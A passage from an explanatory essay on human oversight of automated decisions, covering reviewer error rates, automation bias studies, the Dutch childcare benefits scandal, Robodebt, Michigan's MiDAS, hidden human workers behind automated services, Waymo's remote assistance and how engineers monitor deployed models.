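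The child welfare teams in Douglas County discussed each report before they looked at the score, and they still found ways to dismiss scores they disliked. Recording a first judgement exposes this stubbornness as well as excessive trust. It also takes time, and hurried reviewers may enter a careless first answer because they know the system will give them another.

The order of work can make this measure impossible. In Poland, software calculated a profile from interview answers that a counsellor had to enter, so the counsellor would have had to make an independent judgement before entering them. Otherwise the counsellor could have reached a view and then picked the answers that would produce it.

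### Checking the cases again

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Blinding matters because a reviewer who sees two matching answers is likely to agree with them.

The sample should include both overrides and approvals. In the invented example, a second reviewer who is always right could tell Ana from Ben by checking only 20 of each person's overrides. All of Ana's would be correct, compared with about 2 of Ben's. Cleo's overrides would all be correct too, so the second reviewer would have to check her approvals to find her weakness. Errors are much rarer among approvals. In a sample of 500 from each person, about 14 of Cleo's and 14 of Ben's would be wrong, and none of Ana's.

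A second reviewer who examines a case carefully can still be wrong. The radiologists who disagreed about where a brain tumour ended could have reviewed each other's work for months without establishing the correct boundary. Two caseworkers with the same training may also make the same mistake, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. Where later evidence, such as a biopsy, can show the right answer, checking a small sample of decisions against it may be more useful than checking a large sample against a colleague's opinion.

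Blind review costs as much per case as doing the original work properly, which is a strong reason to review only a sample of cases, but not to skip review altogether. An insurer that can't afford to have a doctor read 300,000 files could still have one read 500 of them and estimate how often its list is wrong.

### Counting successful appeals

Appeals cost an organisation less because the people affected find the mistakes. They are useful for finding individual errors and sometimes a pattern, but they are a very weak measure of the error rate.

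American health insurers refused over 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed only about 0.2% of the refusals, according to federal data reported by PBS News Hour. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose that 50 people out of 1,000 appeal and 25 win. The insurer could report that it reversed only 2.5% of its refusals, and a critic could report that half of the appeals succeeded, but neither figure gives the error rate among the 950 refusals that weren't appealed. Those people may have known that the refusal was right, or they may have decided that the bill wasn't worth the trouble.

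The person who hears the appeal can also get it wrong. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records didn't show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. If van Terheyden had stopped after the first appeal, the mistake would have appeared in Cigna's figures as a correct decision confirmed by a second doctor.

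Appeals also reveal errors in only one direction, because a patient whose insurer wrongly pays for a test has no reason to complain. In Poland, people couldn't appeal against their profile at all, and some of those Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed didn't know they had one.

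## Why do reviewers stop checking?

Seeded errors can show that reviewers miss mistakes, but an organisation has to know why they miss them before it can do much about it. Some reviewers have too many cases or too little information, or have to do an hour of paperwork if they disagree with the system. Others try hard to check and still accept wrong answers. These problems need different remedies, and a training course won't help a reviewer who has 15 seconds for each case.

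### Too little time

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded, concentrating on borderline cases, or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Concentrating on borderline cases is a sensible use of limited time, but a reviewer who checks only the enjoyable tests will miss any errors in the rest.

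Reviewers are often short of time because the organisation bought the AI to save time. Rai (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, describes opening an AI-drafted note in a family medicine clinic where the schedule "is always already behind". Suppose a note takes six minutes to write and four to check properly. If the clinic allows one minute for checking, a doctor who properly checks notes for 20 patients will run an hour over. The easiest way to make up that hour is to stop reading the notes carefully. Cigna's doctors are an extreme case, averaging 1.2 seconds per refusal.

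### Too little information

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office used a model each month to score new and changed claims for childcare and housing benefit. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had capacity for. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told staff why a claim had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen.

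Staff, rather than the model, always decided on benefits, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), a letter to parliament. They asked claimants for evidence and compared it with the legal conditions, so they were not simply approving the model's output. But until October 2019 the benefits office applied the rules so strictly that one missing document, or a small shortfall in the parents' own contribution, could make a whole claim fail. Staff reduced or stopped 60–70% of the almost 93,000 claims that the model selected, according to the office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

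Under those conditions, a reviewer could hardly find the model wrong. She didn't know what had made a claim look suspicious, so she couldn't check whether the suspicion was justified. She could only look for faults of any kind, and strict rules made them easy to find. The high share of reduced claims then made the model look accurate. The office also kept a watchlist of people whose claims all went to staff, and it used the results of those reviews to train the model to recognize incorrect claims.

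Telling reviewers why the model had selected a claim would probably not have saved many families on its own. The benefits office compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 selected in other ways. Half of the second group were childcare claims above a certain amount, so the reason for selecting them was obvious. Staff handled both groups in much the same way. When a childcare claimant failed to send all the evidence, the law required staff to send a reminder before stopping the benefit. They sent one in 71 of 221 such cases from the model and in only 14 of 197 from the comparison group.

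Two professors validated the study's design and results, but it can't show whether staff reduced claims the model had selected more often than other claims, because the office picked the files by outcome, with a set number of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims. The study also didn't reassess whether any decision was right. The model accounts for only part of the scandal. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims.

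The British benefits department also hides its model's score from reviewers, but it mixes in control cases, so a referral is weaker evidence that something is wrong. The Dutch staff received the riskiest claims without an explanation, so they had reason to be suspicious but no way to test their suspicions.

### Overrides that cost more than approvals

Polish counsellors had to type a justification when they changed a profile, but not when they accepted one. This arrangement is common, and it lets managers see why staff departed from a recommendation, but it also makes agreeing faster than overriding. If an approval takes 2 minutes and an override takes 12, a reviewer who overrides five cases a day works 50 minutes longer than a colleague who overrides none. An organisation could reduce the difference by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

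Some systems allow overrides in only one direction. According to Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group that investigated risk scores for housing benefit claims, council officers can raise a score but can't lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high therefore has little reason to look into it.

Blame probably has a similar effect, as Albright suggests it does on bail judges. A reviewer who agrees with a system shares responsibility for a mistake, but one who overrides it may have to answer for the result alone.

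Organisations can also reward one kind of result. Amnesty International reports that the Dutch tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. That gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct. It is unclear how far this influenced individual reviewers, but a reviewer who cleared most families would not have helped to meet the target.

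### Rare errors and fading skills

Accurate systems are also hard to check because their errors are rare. Suppose a system is wrong in 1 case out of 500 and a reviewer sees 50 cases a day. She will see an error about once every two working weeks, and in every check in between she will find that the system was right. She is unlikely to stay alert. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that doctors' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard for this kind of work. The problem grows as systems improve, because there are fewer errors for reviewers to find.

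Reviewers who rarely intervene also lose practice, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her idea that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need when it fails. The organisation keeps them for emergencies but gives them less and less of the ordinary work that would prepare them.

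In a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after they had become used to working with it. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The drop is large, but the study was observational, so the patients or the working conditions may also have changed. The study doesn't show that patients fare worse while the AI is on. The drop matters for oversight because a doctor who finds fewer growths alone will presumably notice fewer of those that the AI misses.

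### A machine that gets worse

Besides hurry and boredom, reviewers miss errors because of automation bias, which is relying on a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence themselves. This affects experts too. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) cites research from 2004 in which experienced doctors failed to overrule wrong advice on mammograms in 33–48% of cases.

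A trial published in November 2026 tested whether doctors would notice an AI breaking down (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The researchers recruited 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors in 2023 and 2024, though they call all 48 physicians.

Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. For the experiment, the researchers edited its answers so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

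In the first ten cases, the participants' final answers were 81% correct. The AI's were 90% correct, so the participants must have rejected some good advice. In the last ten, the AI was wrong every time and the participants were 58% correct, which means they caught 58% of its errors and agreed with the rest. A participant who had realised the AI was always wrong in these cases could have reversed every one of its answers and scored 100%.

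The cases had not become harder. Half of the participants classified each sound alone before they saw the AI's answer, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Following the AI therefore made participants less accurate than they would have been without it. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed.

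Participants' trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) likewise reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

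The trial was a laboratory exercise on one small task, without a patient to examine. Doctors in a clinic have other evidence that could expose a bad answer. But a real AI is unlikely to fall from 90% to 0% in 40 cases, and a slower decline would probably be harder to spot. The results are still a problem for the standard advice. The American drug regulator, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

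### Judging first, explanations and training

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a popular remedy for automation bias, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it among other measures. It did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who judged first ended up 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so this isn't strong evidence that judging first does harm, but the researchers had predicted it would help.

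The participants who judged first formed an independent opinion but abandoned it too often. The child welfare teams in Douglas County also formed their own view first, but they mostly kept it and found reasons to discount the score. The difference may be that the heart-sound participants had heard that their AI was excellent, while the caseworkers doubted their tool. Judging first gives people something to compare with the machine's answer, but they still have to decide which to believe. As Schlicker and colleagues point out, it may still be worth the extra time to keep up skills.

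Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research that users rarely study explanations closely, and that explanations can be wrong and can create unwarranted trust in the system. A useful explanation gives the reviewer something to check. A caseworker can check "The claim lists 30 hours of work a week, but the employer's records show 10" against two documents, whereas "High risk because of income and household size" only lists the factors the model used.

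Even the second kind would have been hard to produce for the Dutch model. The Ministerie van Financiën explained that the model's indicators strengthened or weakened one another and that their weights kept changing, so the ministry couldn't say how much any one indicator had added to the score over time.

There is little good evidence on whether training helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, included only doctors who had had AI training. So did *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), in which Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested an on-screen nudge with 72 doctors. Neither trial can therefore show how much better trained reviewers do than untrained ones. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which piloted a lecture and an exercise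 for medical students, describes research on such teaching as limited.

Training can plausibly correct false beliefs, such as the Allegheny caseworkers' idea that being on welfare always raised a family's score. It could also teach reviewers which errors a system tends to make. Telling them to be more careful is less promising. Qazi and colleagues describe the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will reject more good answers as well as more bad ones.

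### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most oversight experiments last an hour or two, too short to show what happens when checking becomes a routine part of someone's job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had an AI assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how it should have behaved.

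The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires. This was action research, which means that they also tried to improve the work as they studied it. In week 9 they introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page where tutors could share conversations with each other
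- a way to send a message to a student
- a single revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far

Before the changes, the workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive, and some called it boring or tedious. Their biggest complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect, and one said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The feedback had no effect for the first two months because the lecturer, responsibly, wanted to check its quality before exposing students to a changed assistant.

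Some of the changes helped. The tutors liked the filter because they could spend their time on conversations that interested them, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. Between the workshops, seven of the eight raised their ratings of how competent they felt at the task. But they still doubted that their feedback mattered, and they wanted the assistant to change continuously in response to it, not just once.

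The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, such as how much help it could give without spoiling an exercise. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority over the course has to decide what counts as a good answer. Until then, nobody can tell whether a reviewer has missed an error.

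The study had only eight tutors and tested the new interface for about three weeks, so it can't show that the changes would work elsewhere. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they found. The filter could have made checking worse, because errors in dull conversations might go unread. An organisation that wants both motivated reviewers and a fair picture of its system could assign some cases at random and let reviewers choose the rest.

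### What design and training can't fix

| Cause | What design or training can do | What needs staffing, authority or incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Direct reviewers to doubtful cases | More reviewers, or fewer cases for each |
| Too little information | Display the evidence behind a flag | Access to other records, and rules that let staff act on them |
| Costly overrides | Make disagreeing as quick as agreeing | Power to change a result in either direction, without a penalty for doing so |
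| Rare errors | Add seeded errors to the queue | Rotation, breaks and separate audits |
| Fading skills | Provide practice cases | Paid time to work without the AI |
| No agreed standard | Show reviewers where they disagree | Someone who decides what counts as an error |

Many of the measures in the last column are proposals that nobody has tested properly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI and an end to targets that reward sheer volume. They also want organisations to ensure that overseers don't benefit from approving an output. These ideas are reasonable, but some take up staff time. For example, a hospital that has its doctors read a tenth of their scans without AI loses some of the time the AI saved.

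More time alone is also not enough. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway through, and they still followed a failing AI. Reviewers need time to check properly, but they also need evidence that doesn't come from the machine and a reason to trust that evidence.

In the Dutch case, the most important remedy was a change in the rules. Under the office's strict reading of the law, even a well-trained reviewer with a clear explanation on her screen would still have had to stop a family's whole benefit over a small unpaid contribution. The office gave up that reading in late 2019. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, it has also dropped a letter that both reminded people to send evidence and told them their benefit had stopped.

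Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to notice when a system starts to fail. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 4% to 12%. For a doctor who uses it on 25 patients a month, the AI's errors would rise from about one a month to three, which could be chance even if she noticed all of them. A hospital that checked 500 random cases against reliable diagnoses would find about 60 errors instead of 20, which is almost certainly not chance.

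The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Nicholson Price, a law professor, wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and wants experts to audit random samples once it is in use. He argues that this would reduce dependence on overextended clinicians and widen access to care, presumably including in places that have no specialist to do the checking. Price told Michigan Law that if a hospital does keep a doctor involved, it should be clear about the doctor's role, because double-checking results for accuracy is a different job from other kinds of involvement. He said the hospital should then monitor how well the doctor and the AI perform together.

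## Where is no one checking, and where are the people hidden?

Even a hurried reviewer catches some mistakes. Governments in Australia and Michigan removed human review and used computers to accuse people of owing money, so the accused had to find the mistakes themselves. By contrast, some companies sell a service as automatic even though people the customer never hears about do part of the work.

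### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the human work that the scheme removed.

For years, DHS had compared the income claimants declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A difference proved little by itself, so compliance officers checked the 20,000 or so files a year that looked most likely to contain an overpayment and contacted each claimant. If that didn't explain the difference, they required the employer to give details of what it had paid. DHS could raise a debt only after these checks.

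Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the investigation. DHS sent people a letter telling them to explain the difference online. It deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letter and told compliance officers to direct people to the website. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then calculated the benefit the person should have received on that assumed income and demanded the rest back, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

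The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Mia, an invented claimant, earns 1,600 Australian dollars a fortnight for the first half of the financial year and then loses her job. For the second half, she claims Newstart, the main unemployment benefit at the time, and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Her employer reports $20,800 for the year.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
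|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $528.70 |
| Benefit that averaging allows | None claimed | $126.10 |

These figures use the late-2016 rates in Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*, without supplements. The first $104 of fortnightly earnings did not reduce the benefit. Each dollar between $104 and $254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. An income of $800 would therefore reduce Mia's benefit by $75 + $327.60 = $402.60. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $5,233.80, or $5,757.18 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

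Cooperating might not have helped Mia. If she had logged on and correctly confirmed that her employer paid her $20,800, the system could still have averaged that figure. People who confirmed the figure got no warning of this. A compliance officer who asked her employer for details would have learned that she stopped work halfway through the year.

Mia's year was not unusual. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for six. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the inquiry, reports in Austaxpolicy that on every benefit, at most about 10% of claimants with earnings had a stable income over the year. For almost everyone else, averaging gave the wrong income for at least some fortnights, though not every error would have produced a debt.

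Having a human in the loop would not have been enough to prevent this. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version of the scheme, which also relied on the employer's figure when people didn't respond. A staff member following that rule would have given Mia the same debt as the computer did. Claimants had been safer before because officers looked for evidence of their actual earnings and could demand it from employers.

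Automation mattered mainly because of the scale it allowed. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

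### Why complaints didn't stop it

By January 2017 the Australian media had published many stories about wrong debts, and the country's main welfare charity body had explained the problem with averaging to the responsible minister. DHS kept averaging for almost three more years.

People could appeal to a tribunal, but the debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so few would have known what to argue. Some won anyway. Several tribunal members ruled that an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The Royal Commission found that DHS should have referred these rulings for a possible appeal, not kept averaging in disregard of them. Instead, DHS did what the tribunal ordered in each case and otherwise ignored the rulings. Ignoring them was easier because the tribunal didn't publish them.

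The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could look at the whole scheme but depended on the departments for information. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful. When the Ombudsman asked about that advice in 2017, senior officials falsely claimed that DHS had since changed the process to fix the problem. The Ombudsman's report didn't question whether averaging was legal and concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the failed inspection probably helped keep it going.

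Only court cases forced a change. When one claimant sued in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Amato's case followed, and the Solicitor-General advised the government that averages alone couldn't prove a debt. The government stopped relying on them in November 2019. It later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel debts of $1.751 billion.

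The inquiry recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that neither had happened. It also claimed that when people appeal some current automated assessments, the reviewer can only order the system to decide again. If so, that reviewer has less power than the tribunal members who set aside Robodebt debts. Carney is more positive in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, arguing that recent and planned reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

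### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar mistake a few years earlier. In 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which checked claims for fraud. The agency had reason to want such a system because it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

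Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators. The system automatically looked for signs of fraud, charged people with misrepresentation and demanded the money back. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who claimed benefits after a cleaning company let her go. She had been eligible, but she was told by letter that she had committed fraud and owed over $13,000 in repayments and fines.

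MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings it reviewed were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000.

The cases the state reviewed may not have been typical, but if the error rate was anywhere near 93% overall, an employee who checked ten accusations at random would have expected to find about nine wrong. The agency could have discovered the problem in an afternoon. Government Technology reports that, according to agency records, officials should have known about a problem with the data more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting MiDAS run without human intervention.

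The agency kept the system but required a person to verify each fraud finding. Whether that was a real safeguard depended on the time and evidence those people had. As of 2023, the state planned to have a replacement fully running by 2025, for $78 million over ten years, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

### Would machine learning have been safer?

Robodebt and MiDAS largely followed rules that people had written. Murray and colleagues point out that Robodebt's algorithm was simple enough for its harm to be predictable from the start. Nobody writes a machine learning system's rules, so its mistakes are harder to foresee.

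A trained model might have been more accurate than averaging, because it could have learned that irregular earnings are normal. But it would have needed reliable examples of people who owed money. If DHS had trained a model on Robodebt's own outcomes, many people who hadn't answered a letter would have counted as debtors. The model would then have learned partly to recognise people who don't answer letters, such as those who have moved house.

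A learned model's mistakes would also have been harder to challenge. Once Mia knew about the averaging, she could use a calculator and a few payslips to show the error, but she couldn't have done that with a model that combined hundreds of variables. Removing the person who looks for evidence is therefore at least as dangerous with a learned model as it was with averaging.

### Cases that nobody looks at

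The most common gap in human review is among the cases a system doesn't flag. These usually go through without a reviewer, as most advances seem to at the British benefits department. They leave no trace like the letters that people wrongly accused by Robodebt or MiDAS could complain about. Skipping review is often reasonable here, because an automatic approval usually harms the claimant far less than an automatic accusation, but it can let many wrong payments through.

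Michigan's agency accused thousands of innocent people and also had weak defences against wrong payments. Bridge Michigan reports that state auditors found the agency's processes ineffective and estimated that it had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or potentially ineligible. That figure doesn't measure what MiDAS missed, because most of the state's workforce had tried to claim pandemic benefits while the eligibility rules kept changing.

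Claimants can also lose money this way. Robodebt looked for overpayments, so it wasn't designed to help anyone who had declared too much income and received too little benefit.

### The people behind automatic services

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri describe people who do small paid tasks behind apps and websites that seem to run by themselves. They studied such workers in the United States and India for about five years. One of their examples is an Uber driver who has shaved off his beard. The selfie he takes before work no longer matches his photo on file, so the software sends both pictures to a worker in India. He can start driving only if she decides that they show the same man.

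This worker is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the driver has to wait for her answer. But she sees only two photos and can't ask him about the beard. He doesn't know she exists, so he is likely to blame the software if she gets it wrong.

Gray and Suri expected this kind of work to last, because each task software takes over creates new ones that software can't yet do. Their fieldwork is several years old, and current models could probably compare the two photos without help. Their wider prediction has held up better, since robotaxi companies now employ people for much the same reason.

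Content moderators decide whether posts and videos should stay online. For *Behind the Screen* (2019), Sarah Roberts interviewed moderators who often worked for contractors and had promised to keep the job confidential. At one large Silicon Valley company, moderators applied detailed rules set by permanent staff. Some argued with the permanent staff about rules they thought were wrong, but they couldn't change the rules themselves. Roberts did these interviews in the 2010s, and platforms have since handed more of the work to software.

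In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, cameras and shelf sensors record what customers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system, and that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, against a target of 50. Amazon called this inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled shopping data to improve the technology, and checked purchases only in "a small minority" of visits, when the system wasn't sure what someone had bought.

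A worker who labels old recordings affects future versions of the model, while one who checks an uncertain visit decides what that customer pays. Amazon called the checked visits a small minority but gave no number, so outsiders couldn't tell how common they were. Many customers would probably be glad to have a person check a doubtful bill, but they might also want to know that a person could be watching the video.

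### Remote staff for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver, but its operator employs people who can help it from an office. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). Its 3,000 cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines.

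Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that the agents don't watch the cars. When the software detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an available agent, who typically answers within seconds. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime. It resolves most of its questions before an agent replies, and it can reject the agent's answer.

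The staffing figures rule out constant supervision, but they don't show that the cars rarely need help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. If every ride produced one request that took an agent 30 seconds, the agents would be busy for only 17 minutes of each hour.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff help the vehicles, and all of them refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo considers the numbers a trade secret and adds that the number of requests is a poor measure because the car resolves most of them itself. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey requested, the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan.

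Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, reports that Waymo had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October. Dividing that by February's 70 agents would give a misleading number of vehicles per agent, because the number of agents may have changed too.

Remote staff have different powers at different companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, lets its staff give only information and advice. A truck that gets no answer is supposed to pull over safely. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

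Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an agent. The ability to reject advice may be least useful in cases like this. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but when it requests help because its software is uncertain, it may have no basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

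We can't tell from one incident how often agents make such mistakes. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, so its arrangement may work well overall. But the software doesn't send a request when it is confident, so the agents can't help when it is confidently wrong.

### Do hidden workers have control?

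The hidden workers all affect what happens to somebody, but they have much less to go on than Australia's compliance officers had.

| Worker | What they can see | Time for a case | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer before Robodebt | The file, plus answers from the claimant and employer | Enough to make enquiries | Whether someone owes money |
| Photo checker | Two photos | Very short | Whether a driver can work |
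| Content moderator | The post or video | Often seconds | Whether it stays online |
| Just Walk Out reviewer | Recordings of a shopping visit | Not public | What goes on one bill |
| Waymo agent | The car's question and information from its sensors | Usually seconds | An answer that the car may reject |

A few seconds can be enough if the question is narrow and the evidence is on the screen. An agent can probably tell as well as anyone whether a passenger has left a bag on the seat. The photo checker's job is harder because she couldn't ask the driver a question even if she had more time.

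The photo checker and the moderator have real power over individual cases, more than the Waymo agent has, but little power over the system. A moderator who sees a bad rule produce the same result fifty times can apply it, complain about it or break it. A Waymo agent who thinks the cars handle school buses badly can answer each question correctly, but those answers don't affect encounters with buses where the car sends no question. Larger changes come from elsewhere. In November 2026, for example, the company took its cars off American freeways after a ban in California, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

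These workers therefore have some control over individual cases, but not meaningful human control of the service. They also may not learn whether their decisions were right. Waymo does better on feedback than the photo-checking arrangement, because team leads check samples of agents' work and coach them every month. Waymo also measures how quickly agents answer and suspends them from live work after mistakes, so an agent can be blamed for an error without having any say in how the system works.

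Hidden workers could contribute more if someone with the power to change the rules listened to them. They see many cases and may notice a pattern before managers do. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, the agency that succeeded DHS, consult front-line staff when designing new programmes, and that managers review and respond to their feedback. A contractor's employee in another country, bound by a confidentiality agreement and paid to answer quickly, is less likely to be heard.

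## Who can change or stop a model once it is running?

A caseworker can override a model's wrong scores, but this doesn't change the model. To stop the errors at their source, somebody has to retrain the model, change its threshold, restore an earlier version or switch it off. In technology companies this is mostly the job of machine learning engineers. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews in 2021 and 2022 with 18 of these engineers, who worked at companies whose products ranged from chatbots to self-driving cars. The engineers still did a lot by hand to keep models running, although the researchers had expected software to do most of this work.

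### How engineers monitor a model

A lender might use a model to predict whether an applicant will miss a payment within six months. The lender first needs a log of every application, the model's prediction and the version of the model that made it. Without this log, engineers couldn't compare the predictions with what borrowers did or work out when a problem began.

Software then checks the incoming data. The engineers in the study set limits on the values a column could hold, counted missing entries and confirmed that each record had the expected columns. One gave the example of data that should have covered 50 American states but covered only 40. These checks can expose a broken data feed before anyone complains.

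Drift is harder to detect. It means that the cases a model receives, or the way they turn out, have moved away from the data it learned from. Engineers often look for it with a statistical comparison such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

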